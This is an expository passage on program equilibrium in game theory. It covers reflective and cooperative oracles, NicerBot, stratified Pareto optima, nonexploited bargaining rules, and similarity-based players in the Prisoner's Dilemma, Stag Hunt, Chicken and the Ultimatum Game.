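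Two programs that run each other and copy the result never halt, but two matching players do, because they query the oracle instead. The only requirement is that both cooperate with the same probability x, so every x from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation) is a fixed point. Each player gets 1 + 2x on average, which ranges from 1 to 3. Since the players query the oracle only about each other, each of these outcomes occurs with some reflective oracle.

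If the oracle makes both players cooperate fully, the pair is a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that cooperates with probability c gets 1 − c + 3c = 1 + 2c, which is at most 3. With any other oracle, a player would do better by submitting CooperateBot, which always gets 3 against a matching player. But CooperateBot gets 0 against DefectBot, so it is a poor choice against an unknown program. The alternatives are to change the matching player slightly or to choose the oracle more carefully.

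### NicerBot

NicerBot cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent. It works like the ε-grounded FairBot, but queries the oracle instead of simulating its opponent. The same equations apply, so full cooperation is the only fixed point. Two NicerBots therefore cooperate under every reflective oracle, as do a NicerBot and a matching player.

With ε = 0.001, two ε-grounded FairBots need 1,000 runs on average to compute one action, while NicerBot needs about two queries. NicerBot can therefore use a small ε without slowing down, and with ε = 0.001 it gets 0.999 against DefectBot instead of 1.

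Even this small loss bothered the researchers who developed cooperative oracles, the second remedy. According to a comment on *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, they began by looking for either an improvement on NicerBot that would cooperate with copies of itself under every reflective oracle and never lose even ε on average, or a proof that none exists.

No player that responds only to its opponent's probability of cooperating can both lose nothing to DefectBot and cooperate with a copy of itself under every reflective oracle. To lose nothing to DefectBot, it must always defect when that probability is 0. But then two copies that both defect are each responding to the other as their program specifies, so some reflective oracle makes them defect.

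### Players that look for joint improvements

A more general player, the locally Pareto player, looks for any small change that would benefit both sides. It responds only to the probabilities of the players' actions, not to how the opponent's program works, and the players have no shared randomness. It works as follows:

1. It uses the oracle to estimate its own probabilities and the opponent's, to within a small error δ.
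2. It checks whether some small shift in both players' probabilities would certainly make both better off, despite the error.
3. If there is such a shift, it plays the action that the shift favours with probability ε, which is much larger than δ. Otherwise, it acts with the probabilities that the oracle reported.

If the player finds a joint improvement, it makes the oracle's prediction wrong. Suppose the oracle predicts that the player cooperates with probability 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The player would then cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the prediction would be wrong by more than δ. The oracle can therefore only predict behavior that the players can barely improve on jointly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate with probability below 1, both gain when each cooperates slightly more, so at least one player must cooperate almost always.

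Because DefectBot never cooperates, the locally Pareto player has to cooperate with it almost always and gets a payoff close to 0. An improved version defects whenever its predicted payoff is clearly below 1, so it cooperates with DefectBot with a probability of only about δ. When two improved players meet, they reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome in which each gets at least about 1.

Players can also demand more than 1 by accepting only outcomes in a certain region. If two players' regions overlap suitably, they reach one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If both demand too much, they both defect. Being stricter helps a player against lenient opponents but hurts it against other strict ones. NicerBot roughly corresponds to accepting every outcome in which it gets at least as much as its opponent.

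A search for small improvements can miss large ones. In a version of the Stag Hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3 for certain, and a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. If both hunt hare, slightly increasing the probability of hunting stag makes them worse off. If they raise their probabilities together, further increases raise their expected payoffs only once each hunts stag more than 3/8 of the time.

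One player could get past this barrier alone by hunting stag up to 3/4 of the time, and the locally Pareto player would then hunt stag too. But against an opponent who always hunts hare, the first player would get an average payoff of 3/4 instead of 3.

Without shared randomness, players also cannot reach outcomes that require correlated actions, such as meeting at each player's preferred event half the time in the Battle of the Sexes. If both players see a suitable random signal, a variant of the locally Pareto player can move towards any Pareto-optimal outcome.

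### Choosing a better oracle

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) presents the second remedy, which Garrabrant developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It keeps the matching players as they are and has them use a cooperative oracle. Each machine comes with a payoff function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that chooses a Pareto-optimal fixed point for the machines in a game. For two matching players, this fixed point is mutual cooperation.

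The oracle must still predict every machine correctly, so it can choose only among outcomes that are consistent with the players' programs. For example, it cannot help two best-reply players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their only fixed point is mutual defection.

Ordinary Pareto optimality does not rule out mutual defection, because the same oracle serves every machine, and for every payoff function some machine has the opposite one. Suppose a jailer takes no action but gets minus the sum of the two prisoners' payoffs. If the prisoners move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each prisoner's payoff rises from 1 to 3, but the jailer's falls from −2 to −6. No fixed point is better than another for all three players, so every fixed point is Pareto-optimal, including mutual defection.

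### Who belongs to a game

The theory excludes the jailer based on which players depend on which others. One player depends on another if the first player's program or payoff function queries the oracle about the second. Dependence also passes along chains of such queries. The jailer depends on the prisoners because their actions determine the jailer's payoff, but the prisoners do not depend on the jailer.

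*Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* uses this to define a stratified Pareto improvement for a given player. A change qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The player gets more.
- Nobody the player depends on gets less.
- Everyone who does not depend on the player acts as before.

An outcome is a stratified Pareto optimum if no player has such an improvement available.

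Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is an improvement for either prisoner. The jailer's loss doesn't count, because the prisoners don't depend on the jailer. Moving back to mutual defection is not an improvement for the jailer, because it would change the actions of prisoners who don't depend on the jailer. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum for matching prisoners.

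The third condition also keeps unrelated games separate. Without it, an oracle that improved the outcome of one game might count as an improvement even if it made players in another game worse off.

In a later version of the definition, the third condition requires the payoffs, rather than the actions, of players who do not depend on the given player to stay the same. A reader objected that this makes the definition stricter than an ordinary Pareto improvement. Under the second condition some players don't lose, and under the third others' payoffs don't change, so it seems that nobody can lose.

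However, neither condition protects players who depend on the given player if that player does not depend on them. The jailer is one of these players and can therefore lose. The new notion is neither stricter nor looser than the ordinary one, because it allows changes that harm players like the jailer but excludes changes that also benefit players in unrelated games.

The later version contains a different mistake. Its symbols for dependence run in the opposite direction from its explanation in words, which gives the intended result. Read literally, the symbols would require the jailer's payoff to stay the same, so matching prisoners could never improve on mutual defection.

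The test for dependence is also crude, and Garrabrant calls it "clunky". In a comment on *Stratified Pareto Optima*, a reader supposes that the third player must give one of the two prisoners an extra ten-billionth of a unit of payoff, and can choose which one. Everyone's payoff now depends on everyone's actions, so the third player counts as a full participant, and every fixed point is optimal again. The reply acknowledges the problem and says the researchers have not found a better notion of dependence.

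An irrelevant query has the same effect. If one prisoner's program asks the oracle about the jailer, both prisoners come to depend on the jailer. A player could therefore deliberately stop the oracle from choosing mutual cooperation.

### When cooperative oracles exist

*Stratified Pareto Optima* proves that a stratified optimum exists when there are finitely many players. The proof starts with a group of players who depend only on one another and chooses a Pareto-optimal fixed point for them. It then holds their actions fixed and does the same for players who depend only on this group and on one another, repeating this step until it has covered every player. In the game with the jailer, the jailer comes last, when there is nothing left for him to decide.

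The proof can fail with infinitely many players. In one example, the players form a line that extends forever in both directions, and each wants to play action 1 as often as possible. Each player must play 1 with half the probability that the previous player does, unless the previous player never plays 1, in which case the player may choose any probability.

In every fixed point, either nobody ever plays 1, or some player is the first to play it and the probabilities then halve from one player to the next. In both cases, a player further back could switch to playing 1 with certainty. This might hurt later players, but their losses don't count, because the player who switched does not depend on them. There is always someone further back, so no fixed point is a stratified optimum for everyone.

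To cover such cases, the theory also accepts limits of outcomes that are optimal for a given player. If the first player to play 1 is extremely far back, everyone nearby plays it with a tiny probability. The outcome where nobody plays 1 is the limit of these outcomes, so it is acceptable.

With this weaker requirement, some reflective oracle is acceptable for all machines at once. The same oracle can give a full stratified optimum to every finite group of players whose chains of dependence on other groups eventually end. This covers almost every game that game theorists study.

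A second theorem concerns which outcomes can occur in a particular game. It applies if

- there are finitely many players, each with finitely many actions,
- the players query the oracle only about one another,
- their programs always halt, and
- their probabilities change continuously with those of the others.

Every fixed point of the game then arises from some reflective oracle, and every Pareto-optimal fixed point arises from some cooperative oracle.

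It is unclear whether the theorem needs continuity. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (2018) reports that the existence proof carries over from strategies to oracles, but treats starting from an arbitrary point as a separate step.

The difficulty in the title arises, for example, when a player with three actions makes the same borderline query twice, then plays *a* after two yeses, *b* after two noes and *c* otherwise. An oracle could make this player always play *a* or always play *b*, but it couldn't make the player choose each half the time, because independent answers would sometimes differ.

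The theory remains unfinished. Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a coauthor was preparing a formal paper, but a reader who looked for it a few years later could not find it. The post that states the two theorems sketches a proof of the first and omits the other proofs because they are long. *Distributed Cooperation* gives a procedure for finding the kind of Pareto-optimal point that a cooperative oracle would produce, for any finite number of players and actions.

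### Bargaining over a fair outcome

Players may disagree about which outcome is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests that a player should accept an outcome worse for them than the one they consider fair only if it is also worse for the opponent.

*Nonexploited Bargaining* applies this to players with an oracle. Each player specifies a fair set, the outcomes it accepts. A player may accept outcomes that exploit others. The oracle then chooses a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that everyone accepts.

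The fair sets must share an outcome, so the post requires each set to come from a rule for responding to the other players. The rule must always allow at least one response and meet the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which then guarantees at least one outcome that every player accepts. One can then find a Pareto-optimal outcome by maximising the first player's payoff among such outcomes, then the second's among those that remain, and so on.

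Suppose each player accepts any outcome in which they cooperate no more often than their opponent. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, both accept when p ≤ q and q ≤ p, which means p = q. The best such outcome is mutual cooperation.

Now suppose each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it a payoff of 3.1 and the other 2.7. Each could insist on cooperating at most 90% as often as the other, but if both did so, the only outcome acceptable to both would be mutual defection.

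The post uses a gentler rule. For each unit by which a player falls short of their target, they lower the most they will let the opponent get by 0.1. With the standard payoffs, player 1 accepts an outcome if

u_2 ≤ 2.7 − 0.1(3.1 − u_1),

and player 2 uses the same rule with the payoffs exchanged. The opponent's best option is still to accept 2.7, so neither player gives the other a reason to hold out. When both use the rule, each cooperates about 83% of the time and gets about 2.66. Their disagreement costs each of them only 0.34 compared with mutual cooperation. Two players whose CliqueBots aimed for different outcomes would get 1 each.

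On its own, this rule is too generous to DefectBot, because it lets player 1 cooperate with DefectBot up to 48% of the time, for a payoff as low as 0.52. Player 1 can prevent this by also rejecting outcomes in which they get less than 1. The added condition does not change the result when the two players with conflicting demands meet.

The Ultimatum Game raises the same problem. Player A proposes a way to split $100, and player B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, both get nothing. If A knows that B will reject anything below $90, A does best by offering $90, so B has a reason to adopt this policy. Likewise, A has a reason to insist on keeping $90 if B will accept $10. If both players adopt these policies, B rejects A's offer and both get nothing.

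Suppose instead that B considers an equal split fair. If A offers x dollars and x is less than 50, B rejects the offer with probability

k(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where k is between 1 and 2. With k = 1, A expects exactly $50 from every offer below $50, so a lower offer brings no gain. With a larger k, A loses by offering less.

If A sincerely considers a 60–40 split fair and offers $40, B rejects the offer one time in six when k = 1, so A expects $50 and B expects $33.33. With k = 1.1, A expects $49 and B about $32.67, so both do worse than with an equal split, as Yudkowsky's principle requires.

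These methods leave each player to decide what counts as fair. A player risks more refusals by demanding more, and risks being taken advantage of by more opponents if it demands less. One candidate for a fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains from agreement. It is unknown whether some natural algorithm would lead players to it. Garrabrant calls the problem of defining what is fair to oneself "still wide open".

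### Difficult opponents

The table shows how the matching player does in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperative oracle:

| Opponent | Matching player cooperates | Opponent cooperates | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching player | always | always | 3, 3 |
| CooperateBot | always | always | 3, 3 |
| Best-reply player | never | never | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates with probability 0.01 less than the matching player | never | never | 1, 1 |
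| Cooperates with probability 0.1 more, up to 1 | always | always | 3, 3 |

The fourth opponent undercuts the matching player by only one percentage point, but cooperation collapses completely. If the matching player cooperates with probability x, the opponent cooperates with probability x − 0.01, or 0 if that is negative. The matching player must cooperate with the same probability as the opponent, so the only fixed point is mutual defection. This gives opponents a reason not to undercut, since an opponent that always cooperated would get 3.

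NicerBot can tolerate some undercutting, but only if ε is large enough. Against the same opponent, a NicerBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates 91% of the time and the opponent 90%. Their payoffs are 2.79 and 2.83. With ε = 0.01, NicerBot cooperates 1% of the time and the opponent never does. So although a tiny ε protects NicerBot against DefectBot, it makes cooperation fragile when the opponent undercuts slightly.

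The matching player could get more against the last opponent in the table. If it cooperated only 90% of the time, the opponent would still always cooperate, and the matching player would get 3.1. It could also get 4 against CooperateBot.

The matching rule also needs adjusting for other games, such as this version of Chicken:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
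| **Row goes straight** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players swerve with probability s, each player's expected payoff is 5s − 3s², which is highest at s = 5/6. A suitable rule is to go straight as often as the opponent does, but always go straight if the opponent swerves more than 5/6 of the time. When both players use this rule, they swerve with the same probability, which can be anything from 0 to 5/6. A cooperative oracle selects 5/6, which gives each player an expected payoff of 25/12, or about 2.08. In the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2.

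An opponent gains nothing by committing to go straight, because the player would also go straight and both would get 0. If the opponent is a best-reply player, a cooperative oracle selects the outcome in which the opponent swerves and gets 2, while the player goes straight and gets 3.

Pareto optimality does not always identify a single outcome. In the Battle of the Sexes, two matching players can choose event a with any probability, as long as it is the same for both. Only two of these fixed points are Pareto optimal, one where both players always choose a and one where both always choose b. With any cooperative oracle, the players attend the same event, but which event depends on the oracle.

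### Which program should a player run?

The examples use a different rule for each game, and nobody has found one rule that replaces them all. The best-reply player maximises its expected payoff in every game, but this leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A better general rule would give opponents an incentive to choose Pareto-optimal outcomes and would also exploit programs like CooperateBot.

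One candidate, designed by Meulemans and colleagues, treats its own action as evidence about what similar players will do. It has beliefs about whole universes, which include itself and everyone else, and updates them after both its actions and its observations.

Meulemans and colleagues' main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players care only about the current round. Each player starts with a probability α that the opponent is an identical copy. If the opponent is not a copy, the player assumes that its strategy is an independent random draw. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is better once the player's probability that the opponent is a copy exceeds 1/3. Their payoffs raise this threshold to 1/2.

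Suppose two copies meet and α is 0.1. Both defect at first. Each round in which they act alike makes it more likely that they are copies, because two unrelated strategies would probably have differed by then. Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. The probability that the opponent is a copy is now

α/(α + (1 − α)m).

When m has fallen to 0.2, this probability is about 36%, so both players start to cooperate and continue forever. But if a quarter of random strategies would always defect in this situation, m never falls below 0.25, so the probability stays below 31% and both players defect forever.

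These players can also exploit CooperateBot. With α = 0.1, the player defects in the first round and sees CooperateBot cooperate. An identical copy would have defected, so the player concludes that the opponent is not a copy and keeps defecting. With α above 1/3, the player would cooperate in the first round and never learn that CooperateBot is not a copy.

A single difference in behaviour ends a player's belief that its opponent is a copy, so in this example cooperation between different designs is as fragile as it is with CliqueBot. The general theory also allows players to be partly similar. The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical players takes about half as long to describe as one with two different players of similar complexity, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.

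In repeated games with known payoffs, players that use an oracle provably approach an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any possible history. In this equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their beliefs, which need to be correct only about what happens during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can end up either both cooperating or both defecting.

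Meulemans and colleagues show that when players must also learn their payoffs, any deterministic strategies form an equilibrium under some beliefs, so this kind of equilibrium excludes almost nothing. As in Leike and colleagues' Matching Pennies example, this happens because players who fear any change of strategy never test their beliefs.
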